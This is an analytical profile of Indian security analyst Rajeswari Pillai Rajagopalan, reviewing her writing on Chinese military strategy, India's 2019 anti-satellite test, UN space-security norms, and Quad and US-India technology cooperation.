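# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan on military AI, space security and India

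## Her career and her early work on Asian military rivalry

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan is an Indian security analyst who writes about military rivalry in Asia, the military use of space, and technologies that governments now treat as strategic, including artificial intelligence. She is a resident senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in Canberra, a think tank that the Australian government founded in 2001 and still helps fund. She built her reputation in New Delhi, first on the staff that serves India's National Security Council and then for about sixteen years at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), one of India's best-known think tanks.

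Officials and soldiers make up much of her audience. ChinaFile (2018) lists lectures at India's National Defence College and Army War College and talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. According to ASPI, in 2020 she co-chaired the group on strategic technologies for the Indian government's new science policy.

### Posts and vantage point

Rajagopalan first worked as a research officer at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, which India's Ministry of Defence funds. From 2003 to 2007 she was an assistant director at the National Security Council Secretariat. The council includes the prime minister and the ministers for defence, foreign affairs, home affairs and finance, and the Secretariat writes the assessments they use. An assistant director ranks well below the people who make decisions, so the post probably gave her close knowledge of how Indian officials think about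 threats but little say over policy.

She then joined ORF, where she headed the Nuclear and Space Policy Initiative and later directed the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. Reliance Industries, the Indian conglomerate, backed ORF from its start in 1990 and supplied most of its money for many years; foreign governments, foundations and other companies now contribute as well. ORF also hosts the Raisina Dialogue, a large annual conference, with India's foreign ministry. These ties don't show that anyone told her what to write, but they do place her close to official opinion, which is relevant when she moves from describing Indian officials' fears to sharing them.

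Her space programme at ORF included the Kalpana Chawla dialogue, an annual space policy conference named after the Indian-born astronaut who died on the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The conference brought Indian officials and companies together with foreign specialists at a time when India had no comprehensive national space policy.

According to the Observer Research Foundation, she was technical adviser to a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) from July 2018 to July 2019. In a GGE, experts chosen by states try to agree on a report about a disarmament question. Her group dealt with the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS), the UN's name for its long-running talks on space weapons. States discuss autonomous weapons, a later subject of hers, in a different forum in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines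 and blinding lasers.

She also wrote a weekly column on Asian security for the online magazine The Diplomat from 2018 to 2024. She probably moved to Canberra in the middle of 2024, though her biographies give no date. The Diplomat's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan* page dates her last solo column to 6 June 2024. On 6 August she wrote about what a Harris presidency would mean for Australia, according to the *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan* page of APLN, a network of former officials and scholars working on nuclear disarmament.

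### China's strategy, and how its neighbours see it

Her first books came out soon after she left government. *The Dragon's Fire* (Rajagopalan, 2009) covers the history of Chinese military strategy, the leadership's aims, the weapons those aims required, and the effects on Asia and India. A companion volume from the same year, *Uncertain Eagle*, covers American strategy in Asia.

*My Book on Chinese Military Strategy*, the blog post in which Rajagopalan (2009) announced the book, presents its two central claims. The first is that analysts should look beyond the weapons China has acquired to its strategy for using them. The second is that other governments form alliances and move forces according to the threat they perceive, even though Chinese leaders call their country's rise peaceful and its military build-up defensive. Rajagopalan does not try to prove those leaders insincere. The second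 claim is strong because it holds whatever they privately intend, but for the same reason it does not establish whether the neighbours' alarm is justified.

Rajagopalan (2008) explains her reasoning more clearly in *Understanding China's Military Strategy*, an essay in the journal *Strategic Analysis*. It condenses a then-forthcoming monograph, very likely the book. She begins with what worries Beijing: Taiwanese independence, American policy in Asia, a more assertive Japan, a recovering Russia, and India. In a footnote, she concedes that no Chinese white paper had named India as a threat. She included it because the exercise was useful "from an Indian point of view".

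The military part of the essay is mostly about Taiwan. She cites American intelligence estimates that China had about 900 short-range ballistic missiles in October 2006 and was adding another 100 each year. She describes how China might use force against the island, including missile strikes, attacks on computer networks and a submarine blockade. She thinks an invasion is unlikely because it would require control of both air and sea and an enormous supply effort. Chinese planners were also investing in cheaper means of disruption to offset American superiority, such as jamming, electronic warfare and lasers that can disable satellites.

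The essay's weakest step is inferring whom Chinese planners intend to target from which countries their missiles can reach. Rajagopalan concludes that Russia, Japan and India "remain the main targets" of China's medium-range missiles because these missiles, which fly between 1,000 and 3,000 kilometres, cannot reach the United States. But missiles of that range can also hit American bases in Japan, and she herself notes that China could use them against ships far from its coast.

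Overall, she puts China "decades away" from being able to control the seas and doubts that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), could take on the major powers or reach the standing the Soviet Union had in the Cold War.

At the book's launch, Brajesh Mishra, a former National Security Advisor, called the Chinese threat more dangerous than in 1962, when China defeated India in a border war, and warned that India might one day have to fight China and Pakistan at once (Rajagopalan, 2009, *Book Release by Shri Brajesh Mishra*). Her own public comments that year were milder. Rajagopalan (2009) said that many of China's port-building and diplomatic moves in the Indian Ocean "may not be overtly confrontational" but could still create tension, and she pointed to Gwadar in Pakistan as a possible naval base near the oil routes from the Gulf. Another analyst in the same article,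 Gupta, saw no compelling evidence of naval basing beyond the development of ports. Events supported Gupta on this point for some years, as China did not open its first overseas base until 2017, and it was in Djibouti rather than Gwadar.

Rajagopalan began writing about space in this period, as one part of China's wider strategy. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with an anti-satellite (ASAT) weapon, meaning any weapon that destroys or disables a satellite. It was a direct-ascent test, in which a missile launched from Earth hits the target. In an outline of her research on the Asian powers, Rajagopalan (2009) took the test as a sign that China's ambitions went beyond its immediate security needs. One test is weak evidence for that, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested such weapons and India would do so in 2019. She also offered a narrower,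 more convincing explanation in this period, which was that American forces depend on satellites, so threatening satellites helps China keep those forces at a distance.

### Four powers and a chain reaction

*Clashing Titans* (Rajagopalan, 2012) widened the study from China to four powers, with a chapter each on the strategies of China, the United States, Russia and Japan and a final chapter on the consequences. India has no chapter, but appears as the country affected by the others' choices. A 2009 monograph compares the same four powers more briefly and explains how their choices affect India.

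In that monograph, *The Emerging Balance of Power in Asia*, Rajagopalan (2009) argues that military modernisation does not cause instability in general. The effect depends on the kind of weapon and how a state means to use it. China worries her because it emphasises area denial, which means using submarines, anti-ship missiles and air defences to make a zone too dangerous for other forces to enter. The secrecy of the programme adds to the worry, since a neighbour that cannot tell how much China spends has reason to plan for the higher estimate. China's official military budget for 2007 was about $45 billion, while the US Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was $115 billion. The official figure left out arms imports, the armed police and much of the research.

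From there she describes a "cascading effect" in which India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan arm in response to China, and Pakistan arms almost at once in response to India. Meanwhile, as American power declines or seems to, Japan and South Korea begin to doubt extended deterrence, the American promise to protect them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If Japan reacts by acquiring the means to strike first, North Korea has a reason to test more missiles, which gives Japan a reason to go further still. Separately, American missile defences in eastern Europe push Russia closer to China and, because Russia's conventional forces are weak, towards heavier reliance on nuclear weapons.

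Scholars of international relations call this kind of spiral a security dilemma, in which each state arms to feel safe and so makes the others feel less safe. The pure form of the theory does not require an aggressor, but Rajagopalan's version has one. She describes American strategy as defensive and attributes to China a preference for "offensive and violent grand strategies", relying on the political scientist Alastair Johnston and on readings of the classical Chinese military texts. The difference matters for policy because restraint and openness on all sides can slow a true security dilemma, while restraint by the neighbours of an expansionist state may only help it expand. Rajagopalan never quite chooses between the two accounts in the monograph, and texts many centuries old are thin evidence for what the PLA wants now.

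She sees several consequences for India, most of them involving Russia, which was then India's main arms supplier. A closer partnership between Moscow and Beijing would gradually weaken India's defence ties with Russia. It might also lead Russia to adopt China's position on Kashmir at the UN Security Council, and Russian technology supplied to China could end up in Pakistan. India therefore has an interest in a lasting American military presence and an Asia that no single power dominates.

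She suggests that the United States, Russia, Japan and India work together towards "a cooperative security environment", and names a rising China as one of their shared problems. All of these countries except Russia belong to the Quad, a diplomatic grouping that also includes Australia and later became one of her main subjects.

Reviewers of *Clashing Titans* objected to different parts of it. Gurmeet Kanwal (2013), in *Enter, the Dragon*, praised the research and agreed that Chinese anti-ship missiles were undermining America's ability to respond in Asia. Kanwal, a retired brigadier, had edited the series in which her monograph appeared and had spoken at the launch of *The Dragon's Fire*. He disagreed with her scenarios, which warned of a "G-2" in which Washington and Beijing would settle Asian affairs between them, of new Chinese territorial claims, and of the Russia-China partnership.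 He dismissed the first as an early blunder of the Obama administration and the rest as unlikely and of little consequence. Events have since supported her warning about Russia. Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping declared a partnership without limits in February 2022, weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, which made Russia far more dependent on China.

In *Internal Dynamics of the Eastern Bloc*, Raja Menon (2013) focused on the book's theory. He wrote that its central "unusual assumption" is that military growth is partly autonomous, so armed forces may expand without a government directing them towards any grand policy. He added that the idea was not entirely new and compared it with the case of imperial Germany, whose High Sea Fleet fuelled a rivalry with Britain that, in his view, had no economic or diplomatic cause.

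Menon's reading only partly fits Rajagopalan's earlier writing. The monograph calls military strategies "a direct result of the grand strategic design of each power", which is nearly the opposite of Menon's view. But it also describes the PLA leadership as having its own agenda, and cites the April 2001 crisis over an American EP-3 spy plane, when China's foreign ministry was not kept informed. Asia also has the other causes that Menon thought were missing in the German case. Rajagopalan lists unsettled borders, old grievances and competition for energy.

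Her forecasts from these years have a mixed record. She thought Japan likely to go nuclear "sometime in the near future" if China's build-up and North Korea's nuclear and missile activities continued at the same pace. Both did through the following decade and beyond, but Japan did not build a bomb. It did take the course she considered more feasible in the meantime, improving its missile defences and conventional forces while staying under American protection. Japan's case suggests a limit to the chain-reaction theory, since alliances and public opinion can stop the reaction at a particular country. She had named both as restraints on Japan.

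### Nuclear security and nuclear arsenals

Specialists use "nuclear security" to mean protecting nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage. Rajagopalan's *Nuclear Security in India* (2015) went into a second edition within a year, and *Global Nuclear Security: Moving Beyond the NSS* (2018) examined the subject after the end of the Nuclear Security Summits, the meetings of leaders that Barack Obama began in 2010. She continued to write about it in shorter pieces, including one in 2021 on the danger from insiders at nuclear sites during the pandemic. In a joint article in August 2024, she argued that India's responsibility for security grows with its nuclear power programme.

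Rajagopalan's columns of 2023 and 2024 return to nuclear arsenals, a subject of her early work. The 2009 monograph reported a belief that China might abandon its small deterrent for a force able to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate hard. By 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 500 Chinese warheads. That July Rajagopalan wrote about what China's nuclear advances meant for India, and in November she welcomed arms control talks between China and the United States as "a much-needed first step".

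In March 2024 India tested an Agni-5 missile with multiple warheads that can each strike a different target, a technology known as MIRV. Rajagopalan noted in her column on the test for The Diplomat that few countries had mastered the technology. MIRV lets a state deliver more warheads without building more missiles. Two months later she wrote about India's changing attitude to nuclear expansion.

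## India's space weapons and the search for rules in orbit, 2016 to 2024

China's anti-satellite test of January 2007 is the starting point for much of Rajagopalan's later writing about space. The missile hit its target 865 kilometres up and left, by her count, about 3,000 pieces of debris. The air at that height is so thin that fragments can orbit for decades.

The Chinese test alarmed India and was also awkward for it, because during the Cold War Indian diplomats had condemned American and Soviet ASAT tests and insisted that states use space only for peaceful purposes. Rajagopalan (2024), in *India's National Security Space Policy*, calls the test a "wake-up call" that led India to put national security ahead of that principle. Manmohan Singh's government approved research on an Indian ASAT weapon but left open whether and when to test it.

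China's 2007 test also seems, from her account, to have sped up a change already under way. She writes that India had begun to soften its position in the early 2000s, partly to gain a place in the global non-proliferation system and partly because China was supplying missiles to Pakistan. That made missile defence attractive, and an interceptor that can hit a missile can be modified to hit a satellite in low orbit. India first intercepted a missile in a test in November 2006, two months before the Chinese test.

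### A military agency for space

In 2017 Rajagopalan and Narayan Prasad, co-founder of the satellite company Dhruva Space, proposed a military body to run India's defence work in space. Their chapter, "Creation of a Defence Space Agency", appeared in *Defence Primer*, edited by Singh and Das. They valued India's satellites at more than $2.3 billion, or around $37 billion including ground infrastructure and related services. Yet only a small coordinating office, set up in 2010, linked the armed forces with the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), the civilian space agency. The proposed agency would assess what the forces needed and buy it from Indian industry until India had a full aerospace command.

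One of their practical proposals was to launch groups of six to twelve small satellites, at under $5 million each before launch costs, because a large Indian imaging satellite passed over the same place only about every four days. A modified Agni-5 missile could put six to eight of these satellites into orbit at short notice. They also wanted better tracking, because ISRO's main radar could follow debris but India needed its own satellites to work out what other countries' satellites could do and what their owners intended.

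Their most ambitious request was for India to publish a doctrine with red lines, stating which acts against its satellites, such as jamming, blinding or destruction, might provoke a military response. This was meant to stop an adversary from crossing a line by mistake. They did not discuss the drawback that an adversary also learns from published red lines how much it can do without crossing them.

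India set up its Defence Space Agency in late 2018. By June 2019 it was adding a research body to find military uses for space technology, as Raghuvanshi (2019) reported in *India to launch a defense-based space research agency*. The agency ran its first military space exercise in November 2024. These steps resemble the chapter's 2017 proposal, but the press had reported plans for such a body in 2015, so the chapter probably reflected official thinking more than it shaped it. In December 2024 Rajagopalan saw no sign of the full command that was to follow this interim agency, and in 2026 IMPRI's *Space Militarisation and India's Security* still found no standalone military space doctrine.

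Rajagopalan and Prasad also edited *Space India 2.0* (2017), which her biography at The Diplomat calls *Space Policy 2.0*. The book covers commerce, policy, security and governance, including private industry and the case for a national space law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a government is responsible for what its companies do in space, so it needs legal powers to license them and decide who pays for damage. Companies need rules that investors can rely on. India opened the sector without first passing such a law. An Indian company launched the country's first privately built rocket in 2022, and in 2024 the government allowed full foreign ownership of firms making space components, according to Stroikos's *India's Space Policy*.

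India's 2023 space policy largely left out security. Rajagopalan wrote that it read more like a guide for start-ups and that the government had missed a chance to explain how it would counter threats in space. She still wanted more private involvement, because ISRO had a budget of only about $2 billion, too few staff and launchpads, and trouble launching heavy satellites.

### Mission Shakti

On 27 March 2019 India destroyed one of its own satellites about 300 kilometres above the Earth. The weapon, an adapted missile defence interceptor, took under three minutes to destroy the satellite by colliding with it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). The government named the test Mission Shakti, after the Sanskrit word for power.

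Two years earlier, Rajagopalan and Prasad had described how India might test an anti-satellite weapon without leaving long-lived debris. Their model was a 2008 American strike on a satellite so low that nearly all the fragments burned up within 48 hours. They noted that India had no satellite at such a height and would have to lower one nearing the end of its working life. India instead launched a target into low orbit in January 2019, as Davenport (2019) reported in *Indian ASAT Test Raises Space Risks*.

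Just after the test, Rajagopalan predicted that the debris would be gone within weeks or months. She expected the larger pieces to fall first because gravity would act on them more, which is wrong. Drag from the thin upper air brings debris down, and it usually slows light pieces soonest. A collision also throws some fragments into higher orbits. Within days, NASA's administrator said that the test had created about 400 pieces and that 24 of the larger ones were crossing above the height of the International Space Station. Early in 2023, Rao wrote in *A Voluntary Kinetic ASAT Test Ban is Merely Symbolic* that most of the Indian debris had come down while most of China's was still in orbit. India's test was therefore much less harmful than China's, but the danger lasted longer than Rajagopalan had predicted.

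The Permanent Mission of India to the UN described the test as "purely defensive" and aimed at no country. Rajagopalan, who was in Geneva with the UN expert group on space weapons when it happened, wrote two essays that openly presented it as a response to China. In the essay for ORF, Rajagopalan (2019) argued that a worsening rivalry had left New Delhi "little choice".

In an essay for The Wire, an Indian news site, Rajagopalan (2019) also drew on nuclear history to argue that India had to test before a treaty shut it out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967. India first tested in 1974 and has stayed outside the treaty. Rajagopalan wrote that India did not want "an NPT for space", and that the three countries that had already tested ASAT weapons could easily agree to ban further tests. She called the demonstration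 "required" to avoid repeating the nuclear mistake. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted that many others in India drew the same parallel. Her later work is more cautious, and the 2024 paper says only that the nuclear experience "possibly" shaped Narendra Modi's decision.

There was little danger of a treaty in 2019. In her ORF essay that same week, Rajagopalan called it unrealistic to expect the major space powers to agree on one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that three of them could easily do so. A weaker version of the argument still holds, since India could not know how long it would remain free to test. Three years later, the United States began a campaign against destructive tests, but it sought only voluntary pledges, and India could have refused to make one if it had still not tested.

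### Whether the test deters China

The case for Mission Shakti must therefore rest mainly on deterrence. Rajagopalan sets it out in "ASATs: A Growing Response to PLA Space Capabilities", her chapter in *The Future of War in South Asia*, edited by Joshi and Das (2021). She starts with American reliance on satellites, which she had noted in her early work and which Chinese planners saw in the wars in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. By 2021 China probably had mobile-launched missiles that could hit targets in low orbit, and a test in May 2013 had reached towards geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometres up, where many military communications and early-warning satellites sit. China also had jammers, lasers, cyber tools and satellites that could approach others. In 2015 it had put its space, cyber and electronic warfare units under a single command, the Strategic Support Force, which it broke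 up in 2024.

As the PLA relies more on satellites, it has more to lose, so a country that can destroy Chinese satellites can threaten to retaliate. India showed with Mission Shakti that it could destroy a satellite, but Rajagopalan judges the test "far from adequate" to deter China. She wants further countermeasures and closer technical cooperation with the United States, Japan and France.

It is doubtful that the Indian weapon threatens the right targets. A hit at 300 kilometres is little evidence that India can reach navigation or communications satellites thousands of kilometres higher. The weapon is also a response to only one kind of attack. Rajagopalan reports in the same chapter that China seemed to have paused or slowed its missile tests while putting more effort into jamming, lasers and cyberattack, which are cheaper and easier to deny.

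Rajagopalan (2021) addressed this problem at a UN webinar in May 2021, in *Geopolitical Risks and Implications for International Peace and Security*. She said that fear of retaliation has helped keep states from using ASAT missiles against each other, but may not prevent less damaging attacks. If that is right, Mission Shakti is best at deterring a missile attack, which China has the least reason to make. She also warned that deterrence encourages secrecy, a danger she had already seen in China's military spending.

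By December 2024 Rajagopalan acknowledged doubts about Mission Shakti's deterrent value and claimed only that the test seemed to have sent China a political message. The balance has since moved further against India. Rajeev (2025), in *India-China Outer Space Competition*, found that India was struggling to keep pace with China and expected the gap to make a crisis between them more dangerous. In November 2026 India's Chief of Defence Staff also raised concerns about Pakistan's space programme, which China and Turkey support (The New Indian Express, *Pakistan's space capabilities, boosted by China and Turkey*, 2026). China has not destroyed an Indian satellite, but nobody can tell whether Mission Shakti is the reason.

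### Should India have backed a test ban?

The UN expert group that Rajagopalan was advising finished its work on 29 March 2019, two days after India's test, without agreeing on a report. The General Assembly had asked it to recommend elements of a binding treaty. Russia and China wanted such a treaty, but the United States had voted against creating the group.

She has since described the debate as stuck between two camps. One accepts only binding law, while the other would begin with voluntary norms of behaviour because a treaty is out of reach. She considers law the ideal but sides with the second camp for practical reasons. After a Russian anti-satellite test in 2020, Rajagopalan (2020) wrote that norms "may be a better path".

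Britain took that path at the UN, where a General Assembly committee approved its plan for a working group on responsible behaviour in space in November 2021 (Kimball 2021, *A Small Step Toward an ASAT Ban*). The same month, Russia destroyed one of its old satellites, creating debris that, according to SIPRI, would endanger satellites and astronauts for years. The working group ended in September 2023 without an agreement. Rajagopalan attributed this to geopolitics, with China, Iran and Venezuela among the few countries that backed Russia's demand for binding law.

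A narrower measure, a halt to destructive tests of direct-ascent ASAT missiles, had more success. The United States pledged in April 2022 not to carry out such tests, and that December 155 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution calling on all states to do the same. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. That month Rajagopalan published a column in The Diplomat titled "Why an ASAT Test Ban Is Important", and in 2024 she called India's abstention "a mistake that could have been avoided".

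Indian officials and analysts had several reasons for caution:

- **The form of the rule.** India said that it preferred legally binding instruments. But Satyanath (2023), in *Redressing Orbital Dangers*, pointed out that it had offered no proposals of its own, and a vote for the resolution would not have stopped it from seeking a treaty.
- **Unequal sacrifice.** Opponents of the resolution complained that the United States already had the capability and was giving up little, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* (2022). India was by then in a similar position, though with much less testing behind it.
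- **China and Pakistan.** A commentary from Rajagopalan's own institution, the Observer Research Foundation's *An A-SAT test ban can wait*, argued that India should not limit its weapons while China opposed the resolution and Pakistan abstained.
- **Who judges.** The Permanent Mission of India to the UN asked who would decide which behaviour is irresponsible, and how. This is the strongest objection to Western-led norms in general, because the United States has the largest network for tracking objects in space and other countries often depend on its data. It applies less to a ban on destroying satellites, since the debris is hard to hide.

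The military objection is also weaker than it looks. The resolution covers only tests that destroy a target, so India could still fire an interceptor past a satellite or at an empty point in space. Rao noted that several Russian and Chinese tests over the previous decade had produced no significant debris.

Rajagopalan can therefore consistently defend India's test and favour a ban if India tested to secure its position before the rules changed. By 2022 it had done so and could support a rule against further destructive tests. Supporting that rule means asking latecomers to accept the treatment she had feared for India. The deterrence argument is harder to reconcile with a ban, since a weapon that is far from adequate gives the armed forces a reason to keep testing, though not necessarily to keep destroying satellites.

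Her argument about norms is harder to reconcile with her defence of the test. At the UN webinar she said that the two decades without ASAT tests before 2007 had been a norm, and that breaking it had done serious harm. In 2024 she warned that once one state breaks a norm and justifies doing so, others will find justifications too. India used China's test to justify its own in 2019, and she supported it. She could answer that China had already broken the norm and that India chose a low orbit to limit the damage. Both points are fair, but the next country to test could also make them.

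### Judging attacks by their effects

A test ban does not address jamming or hacking. Rajagopalan discussed that problem in a 2019 paper on electronic and cyber warfare for the UN's disarmament research institute, and again in a 2023 column for The Diplomat, *A Consequence-based Approach Is Needed for Space Security*.

Russia and China have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, but space weapons are hard to define because many objects have both peaceful and military uses. A satellite with a robotic arm, for example, can repair another satellite or wreck it. Rules on behaviour avoid this problem by forbidding acts, such as interfering with another country's satellite. Rajagopalan supports such rules but would go further. She would judge an act by its likely or actual consequences, whatever tool the attacker used, and the scale of the harm would guide the response.

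Her example is a cyberattack that disrupts a satellite, though she names no incident. The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, shows how the idea might work. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of the modems that connected customers to one of Viasat's satellites. Ukraine's forces lost a means of communication, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. A ban on weapons in orbit would not have covered this, because the hackers left the satellite alone. A rule on behaviour might have, if states agreed that modems on the ground count as part of a satellite system. Under a rule on effects, states would first consider the loss of service, how long it lasted and which countries it affected.

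This might partly answer India's objection to subjective judgements, since hours of lost service are easier to measure than irresponsibility. But the attacker cannot be identified from the effects alone. The United States, Britain and the European Union took until May 2022 to blame Russia publicly for the Viasat attack. Rajagopalan had warned at the UN that in a crisis a government may mistake faulty equipment or an operator's error for an attack, and a rule based on damage could make that mistake more likely. The approach is also hard to apply to data theft, because the satellite keeps working normally. It is most useful for deciding how strongly to respond once investigators have established who was responsible.

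The war in Ukraine also made her earlier questions about private companies more relevant. In 2021 she had asked what would happen if someone attacked a commercial satellite carrying a military payload, and whether its owner might retaliate in ways the owner's government could not control. She also pointed out that debris from an attack on one country's satellite could hit other countries' satellites and draw those countries into the conflict. In 2022 Ukrainian forces were relying on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and a Russian diplomat told the UN working group that commercial satellites used in war could become legitimate targets. In her 2023 column she describes the mixing of civilian and military uses as a general obstacle to settling disputes, but does not discuss the war.

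### Nuclear weapons in orbit and the current UN talks

In February 2024 American officials warned that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Detonating it could disable satellites indiscriminately, including those of countries outside the conflict. Rajagopalan wrote in *Why Russia's Latest Space Weapon Is So Dangerous* that deploying one would in effect kill the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids nuclear weapons in orbit.

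Japan and the United States then proposed a Security Council resolution that repeated this ban. It also went beyond the treaty by asking states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. On 24 April, 13 members voted for the resolution and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, according to *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2024). Russia and China had wanted the text to cover weapons of every kind. In *Why the Japan-US WMD in Space Resolution Was Critical* (2024), Rajagopalan argued that states should restate even existing commitments, because a norm is hard to restore after someone breaks it. Restating a rule will not stop a government that has decided to break it, but it makes other governments take a public position. That December the General Assembly reaffirmed the treaty by 167 votes to 4, according to *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty* (Kuramitsu,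 2024).

Rajagopalan thought India should have co-sponsored the Japanese-American text. In her 2024 paper, she asks India to call out irresponsible behaviour in space and to work on norms with the Quad. She also contributed to *Asia's Space Ambitions*, a roundtable on regional space programmes by Autry, Hines and colleagues (2024).

A single UN working group now considers both binding law and voluntary norms, with meetings planned through 2028, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its first session, in April 2025, stalled over old disputes, as Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025) recounts. West saw "only cautious progress" that July. The third session, in July 2026, covered topics including restraint in interfering with satellites and the protection of services that civilians rely on, according to PhilSA (2026), the Philippine space agency. The Federation of American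 Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* reports that some states have also suggested a legally binding ban on destructive ASAT tests. Such a ban would remove the reason India gave for abstaining in 2022.

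## China, the Quad and control of critical technology, 2020 to 2026

On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley, on the disputed Himalayan border in Ladakh. Twenty Indian soldiers died, including a battalion commander, and China later acknowledged four deaths. They were the first deaths in a clash on that border in 45 years. In her column for The Diplomat, *The Galwan Valley India-China Skirmish Is a Gamechanger for New Delhi* (2020), Rajagopalan argued that "hedging", India's habit of maintaining ties with several rival camps at once, had probably become too risky.

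India had been warming to the Quad, but Modi had also attended his first Non-Aligned Movement summit in May 2020, and India still belonged to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, with China. Rajagopalan doubted that groups run largely as Beijing wished had much left to offer. She also thought that informal summits between Modi and Xi, like the one in Wuhan in 2018, could not repair relations this time. She wrote that the biggest loser would possibly be Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which had hoped to supply India's 5G networks.

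She was right about Huawei, which India left out of its 5G trials in 2021. India also banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps within two weeks of the clash, and in the autumn of 2020 it brought Australia back into its naval exercise with the United States and Japan. But India kept hedging. It stayed in BRICS, and its imports from China kept growing. India and China agreed on border patrols in October 2024, and in August 2025 Modi visited China for the first time in seven years.

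The clash did so much damage partly because New Delhi saw China's troop movements in 2020 as repudiating agreements the two countries had signed between 1993 and 2013. The Lowy Institute's *Crisis after crisis* explains that those agreements had let them set the border dispute aside and build up trade.

### From troops to technology

Rajagopalan wrote repeatedly about the military balance. In May 2021 she covered Chinese upgrades along the border, and that November she asked whether China had created "new facts on the ground". In April 2024 she reported progress on India's side in The Diplomat, citing the Sela Tunnel, which gives Indian troops an all-weather road towards Tawang, near the eastern end of the border. A week earlier, however, she had warned that without timely replacements India could end up with a submarine fleet similar to Pakistan's.

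India can build roads faster than it can close the wider military gap with China, whose official defence budget is about three times India's. That gap makes partners more valuable and dependence on Chinese goods more dangerous, and here Rajagopalan moves from troops to technology. A company that builds a phone network may be able to spy on or disrupt it. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets for motors and missiles, and can stop selling them during a dispute.

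According to the Observer Research Foundation, she published "Made in China: A Digital Agenda for the Quad" in November 2021. Two months earlier, the Quad's leaders had issued principles for how governments should design and use technology. *The Growing Tech Focus of the Quad* (The Diplomat, 2022) is her column on what they had agreed by then. In March 2021 the leaders set up a working group on critical and emerging technologies, such as AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. That September they added contact groups on technical standards for AI and advanced communications, and a project to map where their semiconductor supplies were vulnerable. In May 2022 they signed a memorandum on finding more suppliers for 5G.

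The 5G plan relied on Open RAN. A radio access network (RAN) is the equipment that links phones to the rest of a mobile network, and operators usually buy it from a single company because parts from different makers do not fit together. Open RAN standardises the connections so that an operator can mix suppliers. In principle this lets a country avoid Huawei without tying itself to another vendor, though someone then has to make the parts work together. The Quad's first joint Open RAN project, for which it chose Palau in 2023, was a very small response to Huawei because Palau, a Pacific state, has under 20,000 people.

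In 2022 Rajagopalan gave a favourable but rather general assessment. She called the focus on technology "much needed" and writing new rules for it "a key imperative", but didn't say which rule should come first. She did note that the Quad's plan to consult on space norms was a departure for India, which had traditionally worked with non-aligned countries on such questions. The departure was limited, since India still abstained on the anti-satellite test resolution that December.

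Rajagopalan (2024) was more critical in *Critical technologies supply chains*, a paper for a conference in September 2023. She wrote that most of the action on supply chains had come from single countries or pairs of them, despite plenty of discussion in the Quad. She wanted the four members to act jointly, train more people in semiconductors and push "aggressively" on telecoms standards. She added that cooperation would not happen "organically", and that India in particular, because of its history, would have to make a political decision to pursue it.

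One of her examples of cooperation shows how hard it is. Toyotsu Rare Earths, a Japanese-owned company in India, processes Indian material for Japan. Japan had learned the danger of depending on China when Chinese shipments stopped during a dispute in 2010. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths and magnets, and Indian carmakers soon ran short. The Indian government then reportedly asked the state mining company that supplies Toyotsu to suspend exports to Japan and keep the material for domestic use. The project had reduced Japan's dependence on China, but the shortage left the two partners competing for the same supply. A joint stockpile or an agreement on sharing supplies would help more than a statement of principles.

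### What became of iCET

The US-India initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) was more specific than anything the Quad had produced. Modi and Joe Biden announced it in May 2022, and their national security advisers held its first meeting in January 2023. Rajagopalan's column *iCET* (The Diplomat, 2023) goes through the agenda:

- **Research.** The US National Science Foundation and Indian science agencies would work together on AI, quantum technology and wireless networks. The White House would also ask Congress to lower barriers to exporting high-performance computers to India.
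- **Semiconductors.** The two countries would encourage joint ventures in India in packaging and in older types of chip.
- **Space.** NASA would give an Indian astronaut advanced training, and companies from both countries would work together on lunar missions.
- **Defence.** Washington would quickly review an application from General Electric to make jet engines with India, which has long struggled to build its own.

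Rajagopalan concluded that the US-India relationship was on "firm footing" and that worry about China was overcoming India's old reluctance to embrace the United States, "at least in areas where it maximizes India's benefits". That qualification proved important. By October 2024 the Carnegie Endowment was reporting talk of "iCET fatigue". Some in Washington asked how India would help the United States beat China in technology, while India mainly wanted factories, skills and economic growth, so even a successful project could disappoint either side.

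The name fell out of use after Biden left office. In February 2025 Modi and Donald Trump launched a similar programme called TRUST, covering AI, semiconductors, quantum technology and space. Relations then worsened, and by late August the United States had put tariffs of 50% on many Indian goods, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian oil.

Space cooperation continued through the dispute. In June 2025 Shubhanshu Shukla, an Indian air force pilot, became the first Indian to visit the International Space Station. On 30 July, the day Trump announced the first 25% tariff, an Indian rocket launched NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA and ISRO had built to measure small movements of land and ice. The two agencies had agreed to build it in 2014, so it is not really evidence for iCET. It does suggest that a political quarrel cannot easily stop a long project on which both sides have already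 spent money.

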